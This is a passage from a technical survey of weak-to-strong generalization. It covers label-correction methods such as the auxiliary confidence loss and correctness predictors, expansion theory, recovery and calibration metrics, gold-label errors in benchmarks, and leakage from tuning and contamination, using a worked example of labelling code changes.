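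In their 2020 experiments, Nodet and colleagues included noise that was more common near the class boundary, where cases are hard to classify. But they drew the trusted data at random from the whole dataset, keeping the class proportions fixed, so it contained boundary cases too. Their design resembles the full-range control, so a good result in it is no evidence that the weights extrapolate.

### Predicting which weak labels are right

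Another option is to predict whether each weak label is correct. This method needs trusted cases with both weak and gold labels, and a set of features, z, for each weakly labelled case. These features could include the supervisor's confidence or whether two supervisors agree. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, for example, use the weak model's internal activations.

The researchers first mark each weak label in the trusted subset as right or wrong. They then fit a model r(z) that estimates the probability that a weak label is right, and apply it to all the other cases. With yes-or-no labels, they could keep only the labels that score above 0.9, weight each label by its score, or reverse the labels that score below 0.5. They could also train the student on the probabilities, so a score of 0.7 for the label "safe" would become a target of 70% safe and 30% unsafe.

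For this to work above the cut-off, the same features must imply the same chance of error there as below it. The trusted subset only needs to contain the feature values that long changes have, so it can consist entirely of short changes. If z is just the supervisor's confidence, 500 short changes may well cover the whole range.

But the relation between confidence and accuracy may still differ between short and long changes. Suppose the small model is at least 90% confident on many short changes, and right on 95% of them. It reads one file at a time, so it may be just as confident about long changes that contain a flaw in how files interact. If only 60% of its confident labels on long changes are right, 40% of the long-change labels that a confidence filter keeps will be wrong. Requiring two small models to agree won't help if both miss the same interactions.

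Richer features could capture the difference between short and long changes, but they bring back the support problem. If z includes length, the trusted subset no longer covers the values of z found in the hidden cases, so r(z) has to extrapolate. The choice of features is therefore a trade-off between covering the hidden cases' values and capturing what makes those cases different. The trusted subset must also contain some wrong weak labels, or the predictor will have no errors to learn from.

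A filter can also do well without judging any hard label correctly. If the supervisor is unsure about the long changes, they get low scores and the filter removes them, so the student trains only on the shorter ones. Any success on the hidden cases then comes from the student generalizing from the shorter changes. Researchers can detect this by reporting how many hidden cases pass the filter and how accurate their labels are.

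Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, predict whether the student's answers are correct, rather than whether the supervisor's labels are. They train the student on other datasets with gold labels to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. When the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on a blend of the question's weak label (90%) and the labels of similar questions in the same batch (10%), with the most similar questions counting most.

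Lang, Huang and Li report that the student's estimates carry over to other tasks and to harder questions. Their approach would let the company use gold labels from unrelated datasets, which may be far more plentiful than its engineers' verdicts. It also requires the extra assumption that a student that accurately estimates whether its answers are right in school science will do so for code too.

### Letting the student overrule the labels

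The auxiliary confidence loss method of Burns and colleagues uses no gold labels. It trains a pretrained strong student on the weakly labelled cases, then replaces the weak labels with the student's answers.

Take a yes-or-no task. Let f(x) be the student's current probability of "yes", and f_w(x) the supervisor's. Let f̂_t(x) be the student's prediction rounded to a firm answer, 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The loss is

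L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

where CE is cross-entropy, a version of log loss in which the target can itself be a probability. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x).

Suppose the supervisor assigns a change a 30% chance of being unsafe and the student assigns it 90%, which rounds to 1. If the student's rounded answer has weight α = 0.5, the blended target is 65% unsafe, on the student's side of 50%. With α = 0.75, the target is 82.5%. Once α reaches 0.5, the supervisor's label can never move the target to the supervisor's side of 50%, however extreme its probability. Burns and colleagues therefore started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Early on, the student learns almost entirely from the weak labels.

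The method assumes that when the student confidently disagrees with the supervisor, the student is usually right. The threshold t also assumes that the classes are balanced, because Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch rounded to "yes". This suited their tasks, which they had roughly balanced, and in most settings it made little difference. But if 90% of the company's changes are safe, many safe ones would round to "unsafe".

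The company could use its trusted subset to choose α, but the cut-off would then affect the choice. If the weak labels are right on 95% of short changes, letting the student overrule them there can improve accuracy only slightly, so a small α will probably look best. A larger α might be better on long changes if the weak labels are right on only 60% of them.

Burns and colleagues tested this loss on 22 language tasks. They measured recovery, the share of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that training closed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But with smaller students the loss did slightly worse than plain training on the weak labels, and on some datasets it did not help.

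Later replications found smaller and less consistent gains. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open-source models, trained a student with 8 billion parameters on labels from a model with half a billion. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). The group noted that Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect at roughly this scale.

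Lang, Huang and Li tested the loss on three datasets with a 14-billion-parameter student and two different supervisors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, plain training | Student, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science questions) | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 |
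| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 |

On BoolQ, the loss made the student worse than its supervisor when that supervisor was GPT-2, but it helped with the better supervisor. One possible explanation is that the student needs enough good labels to learn what the task is before its own confidence is informative.

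Researchers have since proposed many variants. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) lists one that adjusts α during training and others that combine several weak models, and it adds a way to identify reliable supervision when the data shift. More elaborate methods do not always perform better, however. In experiments by Lang, Huang and Li, an adaptive loss scored 74.0% on SciQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, lower than plain training.

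Other variants use reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of prediction and target. If the weak label is 60% "yes", ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student also predicts 60%. Reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student predicts 100%, so the student can be more confident than its supervisor. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that the confidence loss, with α at only 0.2, helped GPT-2 students slightly, and that students did consistently better with the reverse form. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) mixes the two forms according to how confident the supervisor is in each case. If the supervisor is confidently wrong on hard cases, its confidence will be a poor basis for choosing the mix.

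These methods have the most to gain when the student and the supervisor know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy, trained by a supervisor with 70%, can reach 75%. It trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks with the confidence loss, and attributes the gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model is right on some cases the other gets wrong. If both models make the same mistakes on the hardest cases, the student won't disagree with the supervisor on them, and its confidence will only reinforce the errors.

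EleutherAI also fitted simple predictors to the student's internal activations, then either removed the 10% of weak labels that disagreed most with the predictions or replaced all the weak labels with the predictions. Both methods generally did worse than plain training. The group concluded that, because results varied so much by task, anyone who uses such methods on superhuman models will need a more reliable ground truth to verify that they generalized in the right direction.

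### When a student can correct its supervisor

The confidence loss gives a student more freedom to disagree with its labels, but students often improve on their labels without it. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan offer a mathematical explanation of how a student can correct the weak labels it was trained on, and how it can do well on cases the supervisor did not label.

Their example is a crude rule that marks a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", marks it negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only weighs individual words could reproduce this rule exactly, copying every mistake and learning nothing about reviews that contain neither word. A student that represents the meaning of whole sentences may place a positive review that mentions a horrible villain close to other positive reviews. It then cannot easily fit the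 wrong label for that review without also getting the others wrong.

The theory needs a definition of which cases are neighbours, which for reviews could be paraphrases of each other. A student is robust at a case if it gives the case and its neighbours the same answer. Expansion means that neighbourhoods link different parts of the data well enough. A set B expands to a set A with constants c and q if every subset holding a share s of B, with s above q, has neighbours that make up more than c × s of A. If c = 0.8, for example, any group containing half of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours that make up more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The theorem only requires this of groups that the student could produce, such as the set of cases it gets right.

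The argument is short. If the student learns the right answer on most correctly labelled cases, and treats neighbours alike, it also gives the right answer to their wrongly labelled neighbours. Within one class, let e be the share of weak labels that are wrong and d the share that the student disagrees with. For a fully robust student, under some further conditions on these quantities, the theorem gives

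error on gold labels ≤ d + e × (1 − 1.5c)

With e = 0.2, d = 0.2 and c = 0.8, the student's error is at most 16%, below its supervisor's 20%. Without expansion, the only guarantee would be an error of at most d + e, or 40%. A more realistic version of the theorem also covers students that give most cases the same answer as most of their neighbours.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan checked the theory on IMDb film reviews. Among the negative reviews the rule labeled, it was wrong on 11%, and the worst of five trained students was wrong on 4%. Estimated expansion was high, at 0.85, and the theory predicted an improvement. Among the positive reviews the rule labeled, it was wrong on 33% and the worst student on 35%, with an estimated expansion of 0.50. On reviews without a weak label, the students' worst error rates were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected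 from guessing.

The theory gives the company reason for hope but guarantees little about its hardest changes. These 100 changes are only 1% of the pile, so a student could get all of them wrong and still meet a 16% bound on average error. The company could apply the theorem to the hard changes separately, but the theorem requires the weak labels to be right more often than wrong within each class, so it would not apply in world B. It also requires expansion, meaning links between cases with right and wrong weak labels, and estimating this takes gold labels. Researchers could measure expansion in a test after revealing the hidden labels, but would have to assume it on the new pile.

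If the company threw away the weak labels on the long changes, it would rely on the part of the theory that covers cases without labels. That part assumes these cases have enough neighbours among the labelled ones, so a long change must resemble some labelled change closely enough for the same answer to apply. The theory uses neighbours instead of importance weighting, which Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan note cannot help here because the labelled and unlabelled cases do not overlap.

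Shin and colleagues use this framework to work out when overlapping cases, which contain both an easy pattern and a hard one, can provide the link to hard-only cases. In their theorem, c measures how well correctly labelled overlapping cases link to wrongly labelled hard-only ones. Suppose the weak labels on hard-only cases are wrong 40% of the time and the student disagrees with them 40% of the time. If the student is also robust and matches every correct weak label on the overlapping cases, its error on hard-only cases is at most 0.8 × (1 − c). With c = 0.75, this is 20%, half the error rate of the weak labels. If c is 0.5 or below, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

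Learning the hard pattern depends on the number of overlapping cases, not the size of the whole dataset. In simulations by Shin and colleagues, a student trained with very few overlapping cases struggled to learn the hard pattern and sometimes got worse even at the easy one. As the share of overlapping cases grew, the student's accuracy rose quickly and then approached that of a student trained on gold labels. The company might therefore gain more by collecting changes with both an obvious and a subtle sign of danger than by choosing a more sophisticated loss function.

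To find overlapping cases, Shin and colleagues first set aside the cases on which the weak model has low confidence and treat them as hard-only. They then treat the remaining cases whose internal representations are most similar to the hard-only ones as overlapping. The procedure needs no gold labels, but it depends on the weak model having low confidence on cases with only the hard pattern. If a small model confidently passed interaction flaws, those cases would be left out of the hard-only group, and the search for similar cases would use the wrong group for comparison.

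Many overlapping cases probably lie near the difficulty cut-off, where a change is long enough to have a subtle flaw but simple enough to show an obvious one. This is one reason it matters whether researchers who leave a gap in difficulty keep the middle cases in the training data.

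## Scoring the corrections against the hidden answers

Suppose the researchers have hidden the gold labels of 1,000 long code changes. When they reveal them, the small model's weak labels turn out to be right on 600 changes and wrong on 400. The correction method fixed 220 of the wrong labels but made 80 of the right ones wrong.

| Weak label | Right after correction | Wrong after correction | Total |
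|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 520 | 80 | 600 |
| Wrong | 220 | 180 | 400 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The method fixed 220 of the 400 wrong labels (55%) and broke 80 of the 600 right ones (13%), raising accuracy on the hidden cases from 60% to 74%.

The fixed and broken shares should be reported with the accuracy, because very different methods can have the same accuracy. A cautious method that fixed 140 labels and broke none would also score 74%. The company might prefer it, since 80 of the other method's 300 changes were mistakes, and some of those may have turned a correct "unsafe" into "safe". *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes the same problem in research on undoing the effects of leaked test questions. If a treatment pushes a model's score too low on half the questions and leaves it too high by the same amount on the other half, the average looks perfect even though the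 score on every question is still off.

### The comparison runs

A score of 74% is hard to interpret without other runs on the same 1,000 cases. Four are essential.

| Run | Accuracy on the hidden cases | Method's 74% compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected weak labels | 60% | 14 points higher |
| Untrained strong model | 68% | 6 points higher |
| Full-range control | 84% | 10 points lower |
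| Ceiling | 90% | 16 points lower |

The untrained strong model is the pretrained student answering from a prompt, without further training on the task. In this example, the company could have gained 8 of the 14 points by ignoring the weak labels and prompting the student. The prompt needs to be good, because a careless one lowers this score and makes the method look better than it is. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a highly optimised prompt for their version of this run in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

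The full-range control, whose trusted subset included some hard cases, scored 84%, so the extrapolation loss is 10 points. The ceiling is the score of the same student trained on gold labels for other hard cases, and it is 16 points above the method's score. Ten of those points come from having only easy gold labels, and the other 6 remain even when the trusted subset includes some hard cases.

Another useful baseline is a student trained on the easy gold labels alone. If it also scored 74%, the weak labels and the correction would have added nothing.

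### Recovery, and where it starts from

Recovery expresses the result as a share of the possible improvement:

recovery = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The example gives (74 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 47%, when the baseline is the uncorrected weak labels, and (74 − 68) / (90 − 68), or 27%, when it is the untrained strong model.

Researchers use either the weak supervisor's score or the untrained student's score as the baseline. Burns and colleagues started from the weak supervisor's score and called the result "performance gap recovered", and Wen and colleagues did the same. Hase and colleagues started from the untrained student's score, explaining that the choice matters when an untrained strong model does much better than a trained weak one, as it did in their experiments. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also started from the untrained student's score.

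The choice of baseline can greatly change the recovery figure. In one of their results, on general-knowledge questions, the weak supervisor scored 43.1% and the untrained student, a model with 13 billion parameters, scored 73.8%. Training the student on randomly chosen weak labels raised its score to 74.7%, while training it on gold labels instead raised it to 81.2%. Recovery is 12% when measured from the untrained student, as they report it, but 83% when measured from the weak supervisor. The larger number mostly reflects what the student knew before training. Recovery figures from papers with different baselines are therefore not comparable, and readers can only convert one into the other if the paper gives the underlying accuracies.

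Recovery is also unstable when the gap is small. With a 1-billion-parameter student, Uzunoğlu and colleagues reported 114% recovery for their filter. The student scored 50.5% with filtered labels, 49.6% with gold labels and 43.1% with no training, so the extra 14% amounts to 0.9 points. The result also shows that a better choice of training cases can beat the ceiling, which is the score from one particular set of gold labels.

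A high recovery on one dataset may not carry over to another. A label-correction method from Wen and colleagues recovered 78% of the gap on public data about which chatbot replies people prefer. When they tried it on a production dataset with a larger model, the best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the larger model's own preferences well enough for it to correct the labels.

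### How precise the scores are

With 1,000 hidden cases, the 95% margin of error on a score of 74% is

1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000) ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7 points either way. With only 100 hidden cases it would be 8.6 points, nearly as large as the extrapolation loss in the example.

The gain over the weak labels is 14 points, give or take 3.3. This margin comes from comparing the two scores case by case, which is appropriate because both cover the same cases and can differ only on the 300 labels that the method altered. Treating the scores as coming from separate samples would widen the margin to 4.1. If we take the 30-point gap between the weak labels and the ceiling as exact, the method could have recovered between about 36% and 58% of it. All these margins cover only the chance involved in selecting cases for the hidden set. Retraining the student with a different random seed may move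 the scores further.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used this kind of paired test and called recovery "near-lossless" when they found no statistically significant difference between their students and ones trained on gold labels. That convention is reasonable for a large test set, but on a small one, recovery could be called near-lossless even if the student were several points worse.

### Why the hard cases need their own score

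Many papers report a single accuracy over the whole dataset, which can hide a complete failure on the hard cases. Suppose the 1,000 hidden changes are part of a dataset of 10,000, and the method raises accuracy on the other 9,000 from 95% to 97% but lowers it on the hidden ones from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy still rises, from 91.5% to 92.3%. Similarly, the 10-point extrapolation loss in the main example would shrink to 1 point in overall accuracy if both runs did equally well on the easier changes.

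This matters for every score in this section, including the ones for filters.

### Scores for filters and probabilities

A filter discards some of the labels, so it is usually scored by purity, the share of the kept labels that are right, rather than by accuracy over all the cases. If a filter keeps the weak labels on 500 of the 1,000 cases with hidden answers, and 400 of those labels are right, its purity is 80%. Keeping 500 at random would have given about 60%, the accuracy of the labels before filtering, so purity has to be compared with that baseline. The number of labels kept also has to be reported, because a filter can reach 100% purity by keeping one correct label.

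AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a method ranks labels and doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right label gets a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5. The hidden changes give 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs of one right and one wrong label, and an AUROC of 0.8 would mean that the right label scores higher in 192,000 of them.

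Purity can vary widely even when AUROC barely changes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.84 for their filter on MATH's competition problems and 0.83 on the harder OMNI-MATH, while purity fell from 95% to 69%. The two tests used different weak models, but much of the gap is likely because fewer of the weak labels on the harder problems were right to begin with.

AUROC has the same weakness as accuracy when researchers calculate it over all difficulties. In the pile of 10,000 changes, the weak labels are 95% right on the easier changes and 60% right on the hidden ones. A filter that gives every easier change one score and every hidden change a single lower score has an AUROC of 0.70 on the whole pile, but only 0.5 on the hidden changes, because their scores are all tied.

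Each case in Roger and colleagues' datasets comes with several automatic measurements meant to show whether some outcome occurred, such as a diamond still being in a vault. They narrowed the comparison further by calculating AUROC only on cases where every measurement was positive, comparing those where the outcome really occurred with those where the measurements were misleading. Spotting cases that already have a negative measurement therefore doesn't raise a detector's score.

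Some methods give each corrected label a probability of being right. The company could use these probabilities to decide which changes still need a senior engineer, so they should be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the labels are right. If a method gives every corrected label a 95% chance and 74% are right, it is overconfident by 21 points. When the probabilities vary, expected calibration error groups the cases into bands by probability and measures the gap between average probability and actual accuracy in each band. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

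A method that gives every label a 74% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of only 0.5, so good calibration alone is not enough. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In the example, it is 0.24 for the method that always answers 95% and 0.19 for the one that always answers 74%.

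### When the hidden gold labels are wrong

Experts make the most mistakes on the hard cases, so gold labels are least reliable there. How much these mistakes distort the scores depends on whether they resemble the weak supervisor's.

Random mistakes do limited damage. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy that imperfect reference labels will show. Let θ be the true accuracy, s the chance that a right answer counts as right, and a the chance that a wrong answer counts as right. The measured accuracy is

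r = s × θ + a × (1 − θ).

Suppose a random 10% of the hidden gold labels are wrong. With yes-or-no answers, s is then 0.9 and a is 0.1, so the measured accuracy is 0.1 + 0.8θ. In the example, the weak labels drop from 60% to 58%, the method from 74% to 69.2% and the ceiling from 90% to 82%. Every difference shrinks to 0.8 of its true size, so the 14-point gain is measured as 11.2 points and the 10-point extrapolation loss as 8. Recovery is a ratio of two differences, so it stays at 47%. It is unchanged for any values of s and a that are the same for all the runs, as long as the errors affect only the scoring, not the training.

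The harm is much greater when gold labels and weak labels share mistakes. Suppose the weak label is really wrong on 400 changes, and on 100 of those the gold label gives the same wrong answer. The weak labels then appear to be right on 700 changes. The method still fixes 55% of the wrong labels, but only the 165 fixes among the other 300 changes count in its favour. The 55 fixes among the 100 count as damage, on top of the 80 labels it really broke. Its measured total is 700 + 165 − 55 − 80 = 730, so the measured gain is 3 points instead of 14.

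| | True score | 10% of gold labels wrong at random | 10% wrong, all matching the weak label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 60% | 58% | 70% |
| Method | 74% | 69.2% | 73% |
| Ceiling | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Gain | 14 points | 11.2 points | 3 points |
| Recovery | 47% | 47% | 25% |

The final column assumes that the ceiling student is right on 90% of the 100 badly labelled changes, as it is on the others. The method's score barely changes, and most of the distortion is in the baseline, where a reader is less likely to look for it.

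Shared mistakes are plausible in these experiments. The engineers who reviewed the company's old changes may have missed the same interaction flaws as the small model. The experimental design can also create shared mistakes, because Burns and colleagues made most of their weak supervisors by training small models on gold labels, and a model can learn the errors in those labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, found this problem. Nobody had properly specified the boundaries between the categories, so the training and test data were mislabelled in the same way. Models learned the mistaken convention and were highly confident in the wrong labels.

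Sometimes both answers are acceptable but the gold label is the worse one. In some chess positions, for example, an engine rated the gold move below the weak model's choice. A method that keeps the weak model's better answer then loses a point.

### How common the errors are

Label errors are common even in easy datasets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. The figure was about 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers reviewed each one, confirming about half as errors. Correcting the labels did not change the models' overall ranking. But on the mislabelled images, the models that best matched the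 original labels did worst on the corrected ones. Larger models had learned more of the systematic errors, which suggests that a ceiling student could learn them too.

Audits of harder benchmarks have mostly found higher error rates, though they count different things as errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Only a wrong key is strictly a wrong gold label, but all three can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

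Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who created it, estimated in *Humanity's Last Exam* that experts disagree with 15.4% of its answers. For questions on biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert counts as disagreement. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the physics questions, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

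Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole set in *HLE-Verified*, where they passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some revisions affected only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. On questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a scale of 100. Much of its apparent overconfidence had come from flaws in the questions. However, the reviewers had used models' answers to help find suspect questions, which probably made the improvement look larger.

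Early estimates of a benchmark's error rate can be far too low, as they were for FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, first reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The hardest tier had a slightly lower share of errors than the rest (19 of 50 problems, against 128 of 300), but Epoch AI removed 7 problems from that tier and 5 from the others.

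GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, looks cleaner. Its creators kept only questions that two independent experts had answered correctly. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had new experts check the set and marked 7 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because of disagreements between these experts and the question writers. So a hard benchmark can have few errors if experts have screened every question.

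Automatic audits are less conclusive. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses models' answers to find likely label errors, and flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions that the researchers had assumed to be correct. On such questions, weaker models tend to guess while stronger ones choose the same wrong option. That could mean the answer key is wrong, but the question writers had designed the wrong options to be tempting in this way.

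*From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of medical exam questions, reports the most worrying figures for a test that hides the hardest cases. On 94 of the questions that none of twelve models solved, at least eight models agreed on an answer other than the official one. An AI auditor rejected the official answer to 59 of these 94 questions, and so did a second AI reviewer instructed to defend it. Clinicians have not yet checked these verdicts. Removing all 125 questions that the audit rejected raised every model's accuracy by only two to three points and barely changed the models' ranking. But if researchers chose their hidden cases from the questions that models fail, wrong official answers could make up a large part of the hidden set.

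### Auditing the hidden set

Researchers can reduce the problem by checking a sample of the hidden gold labels, though a precise estimate takes many checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested ways of auditing a relabelled set of ImageNet photographs in which 8.09% of the original labels were wrong. Its methods typically needed about 1,400 to 1,500 checks to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. For a hidden set of 1,000 cases, checking them all may be simpler.

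The checkers should not see the answers given by the weak supervisor or the correction method. *From Small to Large* showed its auditor only the question, the options and the official answer, and required it to choose its own answer before judging the official one. The paper also mixed questions that every model had solved with the difficult ones.

Re-examining only the cases where the correction method disagrees with the gold label, which look like the method's mistakes, can inflate its score. In the example with shared errors, this would uncover 55 of the 100 bad gold labels, and correcting them would raise the method's score to 78.5%, above its true 74%. The other 45 would still count as successes because the method left the same wrong answer in place. Checking only the cases where the weak label and the gold label disagree would uncover none of the 100, because they are all among the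 700 changes on which the two labels agree. A random sample of 100 of those changes would contain about 14 bad gold labels.

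## How hidden answers leak back into the experiment

Withholding a label makes a test fair only if the label hasn't influenced the experiment in some other way. Even if the company withholds the verdicts on 1,000 long code changes from its correction method, those verdicts could still affect the result. A researcher might use them to choose the method's settings, or the student model might have been trained on them before the experiment began. The score would then include help that the company can't have on new changes, which have no verdicts.

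### Choosing settings by the hidden scores

A correction method has many settings, such as when to stop training or how much weight to give the student's own answers. Suppose researchers try 20 versions and report whichever scores best on the hidden cases. If all 20 were really 70% accurate and made independent errors, luck alone would raise the best score to about 72.7% on 1,000 hidden cases, or 78.6% on 100. Real versions tend to share mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, and testing the chosen version on a fresh set of hidden cases would remove it.

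A fresh set of hard cases would not help if the winning setting suits hard cases better. For example, the student's own answers may deserve more weight on long changes than on short ones, and researchers who can see the hidden scores will discover this. Their result would hold up on new hard cases, but the company could not have found the setting from 500 easy verdicts. The same problem arises when researchers calibrate a filter's threshold on labelled hard cases.

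Burns and colleagues disclosed that they compared their students with the true labels many times while developing their methods. They held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks during development. That is a reasonable safeguard, because the company could also tune a method on old data with known answers and then apply it elsewhere. But it doesn't protect the results on the other half of the tasks.

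Burns and colleagues also measured how much recovery improves when gold labels determine when to stop training. A student trained on weak labels often improves at first and then gets worse as it learns the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before it has seen every training case once. On data about which chatbot replies people prefer, stopping at the step with the best accuracy on the gold labels typically raised recovery by about 5 points. On the language tasks, it raised recovery by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with stopping according to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues called using gold labels this way "cheating" and did not count it as a valid method.

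The leak can also distort comparisons between methods. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, using true accuracy instead of the weak labels to decide when to stop training gained 15 points for plain training but only about 5 for the confidence loss. Researchers who stopped both by true accuracy would understate the benefit of the confidence loss by about 10 points.

Even a single yes-or-no choice can leak a lot of information if it is made using the hidden answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests probes that search, without labels, for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. This search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers picked the end that gave the higher AUROC. That choice turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, and no probe can score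 below 0.5.

The company doesn't know whether to keep or reverse the small model's labels on the 100 hardest changes. Any method without this information would make at least 60 errors in total on those changes across worlds A and B, while one that had it would make only 40.

The same researchers used activations from the layer where one unsupervised method did best on ordinary GSM8K problems, and finding that layer also requires labels. Choices that help the methods mostly strengthen the researchers' main finding, which is that the methods do badly on harder datasets. But this choice could favour the method used to pick the layer over the other probes. It could also exaggerate the drop from ordinary GSM8K to their altered versions, because they picked the layer using the ordinary problems.

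### Clean labels used for validation

Researchers often choose settings using a validation set, which is labelled cases kept out of training. In research on weak supervision, these cases usually have clean labels, even when the method supposedly learns from weak labels alone. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Weaker Than You Think* how much of the methods' success depends on those clean labels. They ran five methods on eight English datasets, for tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names in text. Most of the weak labels came from simple rules.

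The first experiment compared choosing settings with a clean validation set, with a weakly labelled one, and at random. Every method beat the weak labels when the validation set was clean. When it was weakly labelled, the methods barely beat the weak labels and did no better than with random settings. A few clean labels were enough to make most methods work, and the benefit usually levelled off at around 30 clean labels per class.

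Zhu and colleagues then trained a model directly on the clean labels instead of using them only for validation. With 10 to 20 labels per class, this matched or beat COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods, on most of the classification tasks. Finding names in text required more labelled data, between 50 and 400 sentences depending on the dataset.

The fairest comparison trains every method on the clean labels after it has learned from the weak ones. In that comparison, the sophisticated methods lost most of their advantage over simply training on the weak labels and then the clean ones. With 50 clean labels per class, or 500 sentences, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

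Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the datasets were too easy. They measured the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on those alone works as well as using weak labels too. They confirmed the original result on six of the older datasets, and on four of those the crossover was below 200 labels. They then built a benchmark with more classes, less balanced data and tasks that need expertise. The crossover was above 1,000 labels for sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types and for sorting product reviews into 31. For spotting unfair contract terms, training on clean labels alone never caught up, even with all 200 available. Writing better rules for a chemistry dataset also moved the crossover from about 800 labels to 1,600.

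The reply shows that weak labels can help a lot on difficult tasks, but not that methods can work without clean labels. Zhang and colleagues still used clean validation labels to decide when to stop training. For several datasets, the rule writers had also looked at about 250 clean examples that the model trained only on clean labels did not receive. Both studies used fairly small language models, so the crossover may be different for a large student model that can already do much of the task.

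In both studies, the clean labels came from the same mix of cases as the test, so neither shows what happens when those labels cover only easy cases. One result suggests that labels on easy cases may be less useful. Zhu and colleagues found that training on clean labels helped most when about half of them contradicted the weak labels, and much less when over 70% agreed. If the small model is right on 95% of short changes, the company's 500 verdicts will contain few contradictions to learn from.

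A test of label correction should count every gold label used, including those used only for validation. If researchers used 100 gold labels from hard cases to decide when to stop training, the method should have to beat a student trained on those 100 labels.

### Answers the student has already read

Researchers can follow every rule above and still have a leak, known as benchmark contamination, if the strong student's pretraining data included the hidden answers. When the student overrides a wrong weak label with a memorized answer, the result looks just like a correction.

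Suppose the student has memorized the answers to 200 of the 1,000 hidden changes, and the correction does nothing on the other 800, leaving accuracy there at 60%. The method gets 480 + 200 = 680 right, an apparent gain of 8 points. If the ceiling student has memorized the same 200 and gets 90% of the other 800 right, it scores 92%, so recovery is 8 / 32, or 25%, even though the correction had no effect. Memorization also hides part of any failure to extrapolate, because the student recalls those 200 answers whether or not the trusted subset contained hard cases. A true extrapolation loss of 10 points would be measured as 8.

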